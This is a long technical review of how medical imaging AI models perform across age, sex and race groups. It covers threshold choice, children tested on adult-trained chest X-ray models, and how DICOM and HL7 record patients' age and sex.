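|---|---|---|
| Average score, healthy | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average score, diseased | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| False positive rate at a threshold of 1 | 16% | 31% |
| Sensitivity at a threshold of 1 | 69% | 84% |

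The AUROC is the same in both groups, but group B gets more false alarms and fewer missed diagnoses. Which group is worse off depends on how much harm each kind of error causes.

Lotfinia and colleagues tested how common this pattern is, using 702,206 images from ten collections of chest X-rays, skin photographs and eye images. Their main experiment covered 133 models, 117 of them for chest X-rays. Each model combined one of 13 public encoders, which turn images into lists of numbers, with a simple classifier for one finding. For each model, they chose the threshold that gave 80% sensitivity on the validation images and used it for every group and hospital.

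#### Results by sex

The table shows how many chest X-ray models had a significant difference between men and women within each collection.

| Collection | Models tested | Difference in AUROC | Difference in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 117 | 0 | 93 |
| CheXpert | 117 | 0 | 55 |
| PadChest | 54 | 8 | 46 |
| VinDr-CXR | 90 | 0 | 36 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

Of the eight PadChest models with a difference in AUROC, seven detect cardiomegaly and one detects consolidation. The cardiomegaly models had an AUROC 0.023 to 0.036 higher for women's images than for men's.

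The differences in false positive rate mostly followed the pattern in the bell-curve example. In MIMIC-CXR, the sex with the lower false positive rate also had the lower sensitivity in 102 of 117 models, compared with about 59 expected by chance. In CheXpert, this happened in 87 models.

#### Results by age

The researchers compared patients under 40, 40 to 59, 60 to 79, and 80 or over within each hospital, then averaged the differences. AUROC differed significantly by age in 64 of the 117 chest X-ray models, and the false positive rate did in 116. Many of the models are therefore better at telling diseased from healthy patients in some age bands than in others, and changing the threshold can't remove that difference. The researchers didn't identify the cause.

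The same problem appeared outside chest X-rays. The false positive rate differed significantly by age in all eight skin models and all eight eye models. In the median skin model, the age band with the highest rate had 32 more false positives per 100 healthy images than the band with the lowest. In the median eye model, the difference was 42 per 100.

#### Race, insurance and the role of age

Lotfinia and colleagues compared chest X-ray models by race in the two hospitals that recorded it, and found no significant difference in AUROC within either hospital for any model. The false positive rate differed by race in 107 of 117 models in MIMIC-CXR, by a median of 12 false alarms per 100 images without the finding, and in 54 models in CheXpert, by a median of 6. Pooling data from all the hospitals produced significant AUROC differences by race in 40 models, probably because the hospitals had different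 mixes of patients. Analysts with data from several hospitals should therefore report results for each hospital separately.

The comparison by insurance shows why researchers need patients' ages even when they aren't studying age. Within hospitals, AUROC differed significantly between insurance groups for 59 models. But people aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of the X-rays of patients on Medicare, the US programme mainly for older people, and 28% of those of patients on Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. When the researchers compared insurance groups within age bands, they found no significant difference in AUROC. Without recorded ages, they could have mistaken an effect of age for an effect of insurance.

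A nonsignificant difference in AUROC doesn't prove that a model performs equally well across groups. In MIMIC-CXR, the typical test could detect a racial difference only if it exceeded about 0.08, and the median observed difference was 0.06. For sex, the smallest detectable difference was about 0.035 when averaged over hospitals. The study also used only simple classifiers on fixed encoders, so the results may differ for models with every layer trained for the diagnosis.

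### The dispute over underdiagnosis

Earlier studies had found large differences by age and sex, but researchers disagreed about what those differences meant. In *CheXclusion* (2020), Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues measured the difference in sensitivity between the best- and worst-served groups, averaged over all labels.

| Training and test data | Average gap by sex | Average gap by age |
|---|---|---|
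| MIMIC-CXR | 7.2 points | 24.5 points |
| CheXpert | 6.2 points | 27.0 points |
| ChestX-ray14 | 19.0 points | 41.3 points |
| All three, eight shared labels | 4.5 points | 21.5 points |

The gap is larger by age than by sex partly because of chance, since the study compared five age bands but only two sexes, and some bands were small. In ChestX-ray14, the model detected every case of emphysema in one age band and none in another, a gap of 100 points. Only 1% of the images in ChestX-ray14 are of patients over 80.

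*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examined how often a model wrongly called sick patients healthy. It measured the false positive rate for the label "no finding", so a false positive here is a missed illness. In MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women than for men, and highest for patients under 20. In CheXpert, it was also higher for women, but the age group with the highest rate was 20 to 40.

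ChestX-ray14 showed the opposite pattern, with the highest rates in men and in patients over 80. The estimate for the oldest group came from only 37 images. If the model wrongly called 11 of 37 patients healthy, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 17% to 46%.

In groups where the models missed more illness, they usually wrongly called fewer healthy patients ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence that the models were selectively underdiagnosing these groups, since random errors would have raised both rates. But the same pattern appears when one group's scores are shifted and every group has the same threshold, as in the bell-curve example.

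A different measure can even reverse which group seems worse off. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also calculated the share of patients called healthy who were actually ill, and this tended to be lower in women and younger people. An invented example with 100 patients in each group shows how both results can be true:

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 40 | 80 |
| Ill patients called healthy | 12 (30% of the ill) | 12 (15% of the ill) |
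| Healthy patients called healthy | 48 | 12 |
| Share of "healthy" calls that are wrong | 12 ÷ 60 = 20% | 12 ÷ 24 = 50% |

The model is twice as likely to miss a sick young patient as a sick older one, but its "healthy" results are more often correct for young patients.

#### Prevalence and labels

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, argued that the 2021 study couldn't separate faults in the models from faults in the data. One reason is that prevalence differed between groups. In CheXpert, 7% of images of white women over 40 were labelled "no finding", compared with 15% for those under 40. For Black women, the figures were 9% and 21%. Bernhardt and colleagues would expect a single threshold to produce unequal error rates when prevalence differs in this way.

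Their second objection is that wrong labels can distort the measured error rates. Suppose doctors wrongly recorded 20 of 100 sick women as healthy. A model that recognised all 100 as sick would be marked wrong on 20 of them, while a model that copied the doctors' errors would get a perfect score. Because the 2021 study drew its training and test images from the same collections, both sets could contain the same errors. The labelling software was also unreliable. Its F1 score for "no finding" in CheXpert was only 0.76 when measured against radiologists' labels.

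Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) argued in a separate reply, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, that researchers must account for confounders before attributing a difference to a patient's group.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had addressed part of the objection about prevalence in their original paper, arguing that if a model misses more illness in a group because the illness is less common there, the group is still at a disadvantage. This is a reasonable point about harm, but it doesn't identify the cause. A different threshold may help if the cause is a shift in scores, but if the labels are wrong, Bernhardt and colleagues argue that the most effective remedy is to relabel the images.

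#### Matching the test sets

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, tested how much the mix of patients affects comparisons of a model's errors between racial groups. They used 127,118 images from CheXpert and 183,207 from MIMIC-CXR, and set each model's threshold to give an overall false positive rate of 20%. They then resampled the test sets so that each racial group had the same number of images, a similar mix of ages and the same prevalence of disease. Matching the groups by age requires every patient's age, and it matters because the Black patients in CheXpert were on average 5 to 8 years younger than the white and Asian patients.

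Before resampling, the false positive rate for "no finding" among Black patients was 3 percentage points above the target in CheXpert and 5 points above it in MIMIC-CXR. After resampling, the rates in all groups were close to 20%, and in CheXpert the differences seemed to disappear. So the mix of patients probably explained most of these gaps.

Matching for age and prevalence explained the differences for the other finding, but not for pleural effusion. Black patients still had a lower sensitivity and a lower false positive rate for effusion in both collections, and a lower AUROC in CheXpert.

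Matching can't correct wrong labels, and drawing the same few images repeatedly makes a small group look larger without adding information. The matched results also describe an artificial population, so a hospital should look at the original error rates too, which are closer to what its patients would experience.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes both an image and text, so a user can ask about a finding in ordinary words. Two recent studies tested such models by age and sex and got very different results.

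In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) designed their test so that each finding was equally common in every age and sex group. They divided ChestX-ray14 into 84 combinations of two sexes, three age bands, seven findings, and whether the finding was present. They drew 72 images for each combination, for a total of 6,048 questions about 4,054 patients. Only five images showed pneumonia in men aged 80 or over, so they had to combine the two oldest age bands and leave out pneumonia.

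Five open models showed no significant difference by age or sex after correction for 16 comparisons. The test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 percentage points, so it could easily have missed smaller ones.

Some of the models treated the groups equally mainly because they rarely detected disease in anyone:

| Model | Correct answers | "Yes" answers | Pneumothoraces detected |
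|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 69.8% | 42.3% | 38% |
| Lingshu-7B | 62.0% | 48.8% | 67% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 53.4% | 14.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.8% | 8.9% | 0% |
| MedVLM-R1 | 50.2% | 1.4% | not given |

Half the images showed the finding being tested, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 50% of the time in every group. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL missed all 432 cases of pneumothorax, so their miss rates did not differ by age or sex. A small difference between groups is therefore reassuring only if the model also detects the disease.

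#### A comparison with radiologists

A 2025 study by Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero, a vision-language model, with three radiologists on 666 CheXpert images. CheXzero's AUROC was 0.92 to 0.94 for three findings, including pleural effusion, and its overall performance matched or exceeded the radiologists'. But its miss rate differed more than theirs did between men and women, and between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80.

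On MIMIC-CXR, the model more often labeled sick patients as healthy if they were women or aged 18 to 40. The rate of this error differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80. On PadChest, the share of missed cases differed by more than 5 points between the sexes for 31 of the 48 findings the researchers examined, and by more than 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults for 45 of them.

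The size of some gaps is much less certain than the paper suggests. For "multiple nodules", it reports a 24.1-point difference between the sexes, with a 95% confidence interval of 22.5 to 26.0, based on 102 cases. If half of those cases were women, sampling error alone would be more than 10 points in either direction.

The paper reports p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶ for the comparison with radiologists, but 666 images could hardly support values that small. The researchers may have treated 1,000 computer-generated resamples as independent observations. If these images have the same age mix as CheXpert overall, only about 90 show patients aged 18 to 40, and fewer still show any particular finding.

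A larger gap in error rates at one threshold does not show that CheXzero ranks images from some groups less accurately than radiologists do. The researchers chose a single threshold for each finding, while radiologists don't use a numerical score and may judge borderline images differently from one patient to the next. The comparison still matters for a hospital that plans to use that threshold, because those errors would affect its patients.

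Yang and colleagues also tried adding the patient's group to the question, as in "Does this female patient have pneumonia?" This narrowed the gaps for lung opacity and "no finding" but not for pneumonia. The method can be used only for patients whose age or sex is known.

### Whether each group should have its own threshold

If a model ranks patients equally well in two groups but its scores are higher in one, using a separate threshold for each group can equalise the error rates without retraining. In the bell-curve example, raising group B's threshold from 1 to 1.5 would give both groups a sensitivity of 69% and a false positive rate of 16%. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the thresholds first when a model performs differently by race or sex, though they didn't test whether changing them helps.

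In this example, group B would have fewer false alarms, but its sensitivity would fall by 15 points. The hospital could instead lower group A's threshold to 0.5, which would give both groups a sensitivity of 84% and a false positive rate of 31%. Both options make the groups' error rates equal, so the better choice depends on how dangerous a missed case is and how many false alarms the staff can handle.

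Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues raise several objections to separate thresholds. Small groups provide too little data to set them accurately. If a developer uses 20 diseased patients to choose a threshold with a sensitivity of about 80%, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 62% to 94%. With 200 patients, the range is about 74% to 85%. The number of thresholds also multiplies with each attribute. Four age bands and two sexes require eight thresholds per finding, or 112 for a model with 14 findings.

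Separate thresholds have another drawback when the model ranks one group's patients less well, as often happens with age. They can then equalise either the sensitivity or the false positive rate, but usually not both. Equalising both may require deliberately making the model worse for the group it serves better, for example by changing some of its answers at random. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues question whether that would be ethical.

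Equalizing error rates can also conflict with treating equal risks equally. Suppose a model's scores are accurate probabilities, and a hospital orders a CT scan for anyone with at least a 10% risk of a disease. Because the disease is rarer in young people, their scores are lower and the model misses more of their cases. Lowering the threshold for young people to 4% would find more of these cases, but a 30-year-old with a 5% risk would then get a scan while a 70-year-old with a 9% risk would not. The lower threshold could be justified if early treatment benefits young people more, but the hospital should make that argument openly.

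Separate thresholds also make metadata errors more harmful. If the software reads a missing age as 0, it will apply the threshold for the youngest patients. A wrong age can also change the decision, even if the model uses only the image. Patients of unknown age therefore need their own rule. The software could apply the shared threshold to them, or the lowest group threshold if a missed case would be especially dangerous.

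A hospital can sometimes avoid using age or sex. Lotfinia and colleagues cite work by Lotter, who narrowed a racial gap in underdiagnosis by setting a separate threshold for each X-ray view. The view is usually easier to determine than a missing age.

Separate thresholds by sex are easiest to defend when the model ranks patients about equally well in both sexes, the labels are reliable and each group has hundreds of confirmed cases. For age, the evidence from Lotfinia and colleagues suggests that many models also need better training or more suitable data. Either way, developers should set the thresholds on one set of patients, test them on another, and report how the numbers of detected cases and false alarms change in each group.

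## Testing adult-trained models on children

Developers train most chest X-ray models on images of adults, but hospitals X-ray children too. To test whether a model works for children, developers need images of children with recorded ages, and public datasets contain few. A team led by Stanley Hua and Lauren Erdman counted the children in public medical imaging datasets, then tested adult-trained models on images of healthy children.

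An April 2026 study in *Nature Health* covered 203 medical imaging datasets, a third of which gave no patient ages, according to AuntMinnie's *Children ‘almost invisible’ in public imaging datasets*. In the 135 with usable ages, children made up 6,026 of 512,608 patients, or 1.2%. Five datasets contained only children.

### How datasets document age

*Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, the study's preprint by Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025), covers 180 datasets. The team recorded whether each dataset gave an age for every patient, an age band for every patient, summary figures in a paper, a description such as "adults only", or nothing. Users can count the children exactly only if they have individual ages or bands with a break at 18, since a summary figure such as a mean age of 55 doesn't show whether a dataset includes ten children.

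In the preprint, children aged 17 or younger made up 0.9% of patients (4,558 of 489,743) in the 117 datasets with enough information to calculate this. Excluding datasets that include cancer patients, who tend to be older, raised the share only to 1.1%.

The team also read 46 papers from the 2023 and 2024 Medical Imaging with Deep Learning conferences, and 39 of them (85%) gave no patient ages. But only 22 of the 62 public datasets the papers cited (35%) lacked ages, so many researchers could have reported them and didn't. Competition organisers do little better. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) examined 458 competition tasks and found that 18.3% came with a mean age and 19.0% with a minimum age, the figure that shows whether children are included.

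Children had 4% of the imaging examinations in seven US health systems in 2016. This is a fairer benchmark for datasets than children's share of the US population, about 22%, because they need fewer scans than older people. By that benchmark, public datasets contain roughly a quarter to a third as many children as they should.

The count is incomplete because the team included only data that anyone can download without the provider's approval. This excluded most of the children's cancer collections in The Cancer Imaging Archive. The count probably also omits most of PediCXR, a Vietnamese collection of 9,125 chest X-rays of children, which has twice as many images as the number of children counted in the preprint.

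For some types of scan, the figures depend on a single dataset. In the preprint, there were 47 adult X-rays for every child's X-ray, but 70% of the children's images came from one set of hand X-rays for estimating bone age, which is useless for testing a chest model. Without that set, the ratio would be about 157 to one. The ratio in the published version is 128 to one.

### Ages lost in repackaging

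Sixteen of the 180 datasets reused images from other public datasets. Eight of these used sources that included patients' ages, but all eight omitted them, as the COVID-19 compilations with child controls had done.

The same thing can happen on a larger scale when developers pool datasets to train general-purpose models. The developers of MedSAM, a model that outlines organs and tumours, combined 26 public datasets into nearly 1.6 million pairs of images and outlines, with no information on the patients' ages. Erdman and colleagues checked the original sources and estimated that 14 of the 8,508 patients were children.

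### Testing heart-enlargement models on healthy children

To see what a shortage of children can do to a model, the team chose cardiomegaly, because a healthy child's heart is known to be large relative to the chest. The experiment had four steps:

1. Train a separate classifier on each of four mainly adult collections: VinDr-CXR, ChestX-ray14, PadChest and CheXpert. ChestX-ray14 and PadChest include some children, but almost no infants.
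2. Set each classifier's decision threshold on other images from the same collection, choosing the one with the highest value of sensitivity + specificity − 1.
3. Run each classifier on healthy adults it had not seen, and on healthy children aged 0 to 10 from PediCXR.
4. Calculate the false positive rate at each age. Every positive call was a false alarm, since none of these people had the condition.

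The false positive rate rose as age fell among children, whichever of the four collections the model was trained on, but had no consistent link with age across the collections among adults. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, a summary by Lu, Hua and Erdman for Microsoft Research, puts the error rate as high as 50% at ages 0 to 1.

The correlation between age and the false positive rate was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfectly straight downward line. The team calculated it across age groups, not individual children, after rescaling each model's rates to make the models comparable. It therefore measures how consistently the rate fell with age, not how large the errors were.

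Children's X-rays often have less contrast than adults', partly because hospitals use lower radiation doses for children. To test whether the lower contrast caused the false positives, the researchers applied histogram matching, which adjusts an image's pixel values until their distribution resembles that of another set of images. The false positive rate stayed high in the youngest children.

A difference between hospitals can't easily explain the trend either, because all the children came from one hospital. But the youngest children may have been imaged more often while lying down or breathing out, and both make the heart look wider. The experiment also included no children with enlarged hearts, so it could not show how many real cases the models would miss.

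#### The adult limit applied to a baby

The most likely cause is anatomical. In adults, the limit for heart width is 50% of chest width, but *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2022) gives a limit of 60% for newborns.

Newborns average about 55%, so a model that had learned the adult limit would flag more than half of healthy newborns. That is close to the error rate of up to 50% at ages 0 to 1.

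A model that wrongly flags half of healthy babies would be of little use for finding enlarged hearts. If 10 of 1,000 babies had the condition and the model flagged all 10, it would also flag 495 healthy babies, so only about 2% of those flagged would have an enlarged heart.

### A commercial tool tested on children

Some adult-trained software does much better in older children than in younger ones. Two hospitals tested versions of Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial program that scores about ten abnormalities from 0 to 100 each. The manufacturer's threshold for adults is 15.

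Shin and colleagues ran an adult-trained model on 2,273 X-rays of patients aged 0 to 18 in South Korea. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, 2025) used one X-ray from each of 958 children aged 2 to 14 in Germany.

| Study | Patients | X-rays | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | 0–18, all findings | 2,273 | 67.2% | 8.9% |
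| Shin and colleagues | Over 2, without cardiomegaly | 1,514 | 86.4% | 2.1% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 2–6, all relevant findings | 509 | 88.1% | 26.0% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 7–14, all relevant findings | 449 | 86.2% | 9.7% |

Many of the false alarms in the Korean study were for cardiomegaly. The software found 18 of 20 enlarged hearts but also flagged about 135 normal ones, so its precision was only 11.7%. It gave a three-month-old boy a cardiomegaly score of 56 although his heart was half as wide as his chest. In a four-month-old girl, it mistook the normal thymus for consolidation and a nodule, with a score of 88.

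Even without cardiomegaly, about one in four X-rays of children aged 2 or under had a wrong result, compared with about one in 33 in older patients. Accuracy in the older patients was 96.9%, close to the manufacturer's figure of 97% to 99% for adults.

That figure may be too favourable because the radiologist who decided the correct answers could see the software's results. In the German study, a radiologist read the X-rays in a separate session, which may partly explain its higher false positive rates.

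Precision was 57% in both German age groups, so it did not show that healthy children aged 2 to 6 were almost three times as likely to get a false alarm as those in the older group. Precision was equal because relevant findings were also about twice as common in the younger group.

#### Changing the threshold

Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a threshold of 44.5 would suit the children better than the adult threshold of 15. Among the 758 children without a relevant finding, false alarms fell from 134 to about 58, but missed cases rose from 25 to 40 out of 200. The researchers chose the new threshold on the same children they tested it on, so it may work less well on others.

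A later Korean study by Shin's group lowered the thresholds to 11 for pneumothorax, 14 for consolidation and 6 for pleural effusion. In children aged 2 or under, the lower pneumothorax threshold raised sensitivity only from 50% to 60%. These results are compatible with the German study's higher threshold, which covered all findings together, including cardiomegaly, while each Korean threshold applied to one finding. The thresholds from either study may not suit other hospitals or uses.

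### Why results vary by task and age

*Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies that tested adult-trained models on children without retraining. All but two reported worse results in children than in adults, and results were generally worst in children aged 2 or under. In the table, overlap is the Dice score, which compares a model's outline with an expert's and is 1 when they match exactly.

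| Task | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Outlining the lungs on X-rays | Overlap 0.95 | 0.37 under age 2; 0.83 at 2–10; 0.94 at 11–17 |
| Finding nodules on chest CT, deep-learning model | Sensitivity 95.5% | 53.1% at 4–17 |
| Finding nodules on chest CT, older type of software | Sensitivity 83.9% | 68.4% at 4–17 |
| Recognising malignant thyroid nodules on ultrasound | AUROC 0.92–0.94 | 0.91–0.93, average age 15.5 |

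Outlining the lungs depends on the shape of the chest, so the performance of adult-trained models improves steadily with the child's age. An infant's lungs are more triangular than an adult's, the diaphragm sits higher, and the heart takes up more of the chest.

Lung nodule detection depends on the nodule's size as well as the patient's age. The nodules averaged 5.4 mm across in the children and 11.0 mm in the adults. In a separate test on patients aged 12 to 18, whose chests are nearly adult, a commercial program found only 39% of nodules on thin-slice scans. Its sensitivity rose to 68% when the researchers excluded nodules smaller than the program was designed to find.

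Other errors come from mistaking normal growth for disease. Growing vertebrae can be slightly wedge-shaped, which software designed for adults may misclassify as a fracture.

The thyroid result is one of the two exceptions, and most of those patients were teenagers. The other is a program that outlines organs in the head and neck before radiotherapy. It worked about equally well in children and adults lying in a standard position, but the study included only 26 children. Success with one model also doesn't carry over to another. Laborie and colleagues describe a second thyroid model that kept its sensitivity in young patients but had a specificity of only 36%, compared with 52% in adults.

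#### Pneumonia and the effect of the hospital

In *CNNs trained with adult data are useful in pediatrics* (2024), Rollan-Martinez-Herrera, Díaz and colleagues argue for using adult models on children. They trained a pneumonia classifier on carefully selected adult X-rays and tested it on the Guangzhou children aged 1 to 5. Its AUROC was 0.95 in adults and 0.82 in the children. They argue that testing a good adult model takes far fewer children's images than training a new one, which makes testing a sensible use of scarce data.

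An AUROC of 0.82 shows that the model can recognise pneumonia in children, but its accuracy of 75% is only slightly higher than that of a program that always answers "pneumonia", which would have been right for 73% of the children's images. Models trained on children have reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 on this collection, but Rollan-Martinez-Herrera and colleagues point out that such models were often trained on images from the same collection.

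In the most recent comparison, *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) adapted eight image models to VinDr-CXR and tested them on PediCXR, using five labels that the collections share. Every model's average AUROC fell by at least 0.10. RAD-DINO, one of the strongest, fell from 0.92 to 0.79. The simplest version of BioViL-T fell from 0.81 to 0.39, which is worse than guessing.

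The model that performed better in adults sometimes performed worse in children. BioViL-T did slightly better than DenseNet-121, an older network, in adults but much worse in children. The ranking of the two nodule detectors in the table also reversed.

These drops don't measure the effect of age alone. Most models lose accuracy at a new hospital even when the patients are similar, and Inácio and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate age from other differences between the collections. The labels also differ, because a disease counted as present in an adult training image if any of three radiologists marked it, while a single radiologist labelled each child's image. The strongest evidence for an effect of age therefore comes from comparing children of different ages at the same hospital, as in the heart-enlargement experiment and both tests of the commercial tool.

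### Whether to remove children from adult collections

Hryniewska and colleagues would remove the images of the 107 known children from VinDr-CXR's training set, because these images add noise to a model meant for adults. Erdman and colleagues want public datasets to cover every age from infancy to adulthood and to give each patient's age.

Removing children's images from an adult dataset is easiest to justify when there are only a few of them. A hundred images among 15,000 are too few to teach a model how a healthy chest changes from birth to age 17. Their labels may also be wrong, because VinDr-CXR's radiologists were not told the patients' ages and could have judged some children's hearts by the adult limit for heart size. A model trained on those labels would learn to make the same mistake, which including children was meant to prevent.

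Including children's scans in the training data can work if there are enough of them and they are well labelled. In one study that Laborie and colleagues reviewed, a model trained on CT scans of both adults and children outlined children's organs as accurately as a model trained only on children, and adults' organs about as accurately as one trained only on adults.

The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because one is about training an adult model and the other is about what a public dataset should contain. A publisher should generally keep children's images and label them with the children's ages. Developers of adult models can then exclude those images, and others can use them to test models on children, which they couldn't do if the publisher had deleted them.

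Both options depend on recorded ages. Inácio and colleagues screened VinDr-CXR by age before training, and 14,868 of the 15,000 images remained. Most of the images have no recorded age, so about 300 children may remain in their "adult" data, by the earlier rough estimate. Removing everyone recorded as under 18 can also discard adults whose missing age appears as 0.

Keeping children's images in a dataset without their ages is no better than leaving the children out. A developer could not give the images age-appropriate labels, check the model's errors in infants, or even tell that the dataset included children.

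### A test plan before use in children

A product's label is not enough evidence that it works in children. Boston Children's Hospital's *AI-enabled medical devices are burgeoning, but many haven’t been tested in children* reports that US regulators had authorised 149 AI devices labelled for use in children. Only 19% explicitly reported using children's data in development, and 15% had been validated only on adults. A hospital that wants to use an adult-trained chest X-ray model on children can test it as follows:

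1. Define the ages, findings and purpose in advance, along with the lowest acceptable sensitivity and the highest acceptable false positive rate. The purpose matters because a mistake can delay care. In 2022 the American College of Radiology warned that software for prioritising adult scans could push important findings in children down the queue.
2. Collect consecutive X-rays from the hospital, with each patient's number, sex, view and exact age. Record age in days or months for infants, since the normal heart ratio changes within weeks. PediCXR can add more images, but it covers only children up to about 10 and, according to *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), has no patient numbers.
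3. Include adults from the same hospital. If the model does badly in both groups, the scanner or the local labels may be to blame. If it does badly only in children, age is a likelier cause.
4. Have two paediatric radiologists read the images using normal ranges for the child's age, without seeing the model's results.
5. Report sensitivity, false positive rate and AUROC for each finding and age band. Keep children under 2 separate, and split the rest at about age 7. Estimating a false positive rate of 10% to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 healthy children per band.
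6. Find enough sick children. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% equally closely takes about 140 cases per band, but Shin and colleagues found only 20 enlarged hearts in 2,273 X-rays. At that rate, 140 cases would require about 16,000 X-rays, so hospitals may need to pool their cases.
7. If the adult threshold works poorly, choose a new one on some of the children and test it on the others.
8. Run the model in the background on new patients before doctors see its results. Then switch it on only for the ages and findings that passed. A hospital might, for example, allow pneumothorax alerts from age 2 but turn off cardiomegaly alerts for all young children.

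The last step works only if the software receives the correct age. If the age field is empty or contains an unexplained 0, the software should withhold its result until a staff member enters the age.

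## Recording and reporting age and sex

Some entries are ambiguous, such as an age of 0 or a sex of "O". The people who build a collection often know what these entries mean, but later users can rarely tell. The builders should therefore record what each value means and why any values are missing.

### The DICOM fields

DICOM (2025) and DICOM (2026), two recent editions of the standard, define five fields that matter here.

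| Field | Tag | Rule | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's Birth Date | (0010,0030) | Must be present but can be empty | Date of birth |
| Patient's Age | (0010,1010) | Optional | Age when the study started, with its unit |
| Patient's Sex | (0010,0040) | Must be present but can be empty | M, F or O |
| Gender Identity | (0010,0041) | Optional | The patient's own answer when asked |
| Sex Parameters for Clinical Use | (0010,0043) | Optional | Which reference ranges or settings to apply |

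A file can therefore follow the standard and contain neither an age nor a sex.

If a hospital fills in only the birth date, the publisher has to calculate the patient's age at each X-ray before removing the birth and imaging dates.

The unit of age matters most for small children. The age format in DICOM (2026) allows units smaller than years, so publishers can give ages in days or weeks for newborns, and in months up to the age of two. A baby's age then won't look like a placeholder for a missing value. In a spreadsheet, the number and the unit belong in separate columns.

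### What the sex field means

"Sex" can mean the sex recorded at a patient's birth or the administrative sex in a hospital's registration system. Some forms use the word for gender identity, a person's own sense of being a man, a woman or something else. The three agree for most patients but can differ for transgender people and for some people born with atypical sex characteristics.

DICOM leaves the meaning of M, F and O to each hospital, and scanners often copy the value from the hospital's order. If two hospitals with different definitions contribute to one collection, the same letter can mean different things. The sex field also holds only one value per patient, so it can't show that a hospital recorded someone as male at one scan and female at the next.

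Code lists differ too. NHS Digital's *Sex* (2003), a list for the British health service, uses 0 when nobody has recorded the patient's sex and 9 when staff can't classify the person as male or female. KCR's *Sex*, a page from a US cancer registry's coding manual, uses 9 for "not stated" and "unknown". A program that merged the two sources and treated every 9 as missing would no longer distinguish British patients whose sex was indeterminate from patients whose sex was unknown.

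The registry's manual also shows why the source of a value matters. For cases diagnosed from 2026, staff record the sex designated at birth. If they don't know it, they enter "male" for a tumour of the male genital organs and "female" for one of the female genital organs. That is sensible for a registry, but a patient of unknown sex then gets a value if the diagnosis is prostate cancer and none if it is lung cancer. Anyone who trains a model on such data needs to know which values staff inferred from the diagnosis.

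Few studies explain where their data on patients' sex or gender came from. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* (Ong, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) examined 90 studies of AI for eye care funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Of the 44 that reported patients' sex, only 12 described how it was determined. None of the 14 that reported gender described how it was determined.

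HL7, an organisation that sets standards for exchanging health records, has a separate category, "recorded sex or gender", for values of uncertain meaning. It covers entries in existing systems that are known not to represent gender identity or sex for clinical use. For most existing image collections, "sex as recorded at hospital registration" is the most accurate description. Publishers should write "biological sex" or "gender" only if they know the hospital asked for it.

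### Sex used in clinical decisions

Supplement 233 added the newer DICOM fields to fix the "oversimplified single M/F coding". The field most relevant to diagnosis is Sex Parameters for Clinical Use, which HL7 defines as a categorisation of sex for a particular context, based on observable information such as a patient's organs, hormone levels or genetic tests.

The field tells staff and software which reference ranges to apply. For example, formulas that estimate kidney function from a blood test differ for men and women. HL7 provides four codes:

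- "Male-typical" and "female-typical" mean that the usual ranges for that sex apply.
- "Specified" means that neither set may fit, and a comment or other observations may explain what to use instead.
- "Unknown" means that the information is not available.

A patient can have several entries, each with a start and end date. In DICOM's example, a man has his testicles removed because of cancer. The first entry, "male-typical", runs from birth to the operation. The second begins at the operation and indicates that neither the male nor the female ranges are typical for him. In another example, from the explanatory part of DICOM (2026), a heart examination has the code "male-typical" and a comment that hormone treatment calls for different reference values in one blood test.

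DICOM lists choosing settings for diagnostic algorithms as a possible use of the field, so a hospital could use it to give a model the patient's sex. But the developer may have trained the model on administrative sex, which could differ from the field's value for exactly the patients the new field is meant for. In that case, the developer would have to test the model on such patients or have the software ask a doctor which value to use.

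DICOM allows a hospital to leave Patient's Sex empty to signal that readers should look at the newer fields instead. An auditor who checks only Patient's Sex would record these patients' sex as missing. Because the newer fields are all optional, older collections are unlikely to have them.

### Codes for missing values

A publisher should leave a missing value empty and put the reason in a separate column. HL7's *DataAbsentReason* (2019) has codes for most situations.

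| What happened | Code |
|---|---|
| Staff asked, but the person did not know | asked-unknown |
| Staff asked, but the person declined to answer | asked-declined |
| Nobody asked | not-asked |
| The hospital's software could not store the value | unsupported |
| Someone removed the value for privacy | masked |
| An error destroyed the value | error |
| The value should exist, but nobody knows it or why it is missing | unknown |

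Codes that record why a patient's age or sex is missing help later users decide how to handle the gap. A hospital may be able to supply an age that was masked, but it can't look up an answer that a patient declined to give. The codes also help to explain why values are missing more often for some diagnoses than for others, if the publisher counts each reason separately for each diagnostic label.

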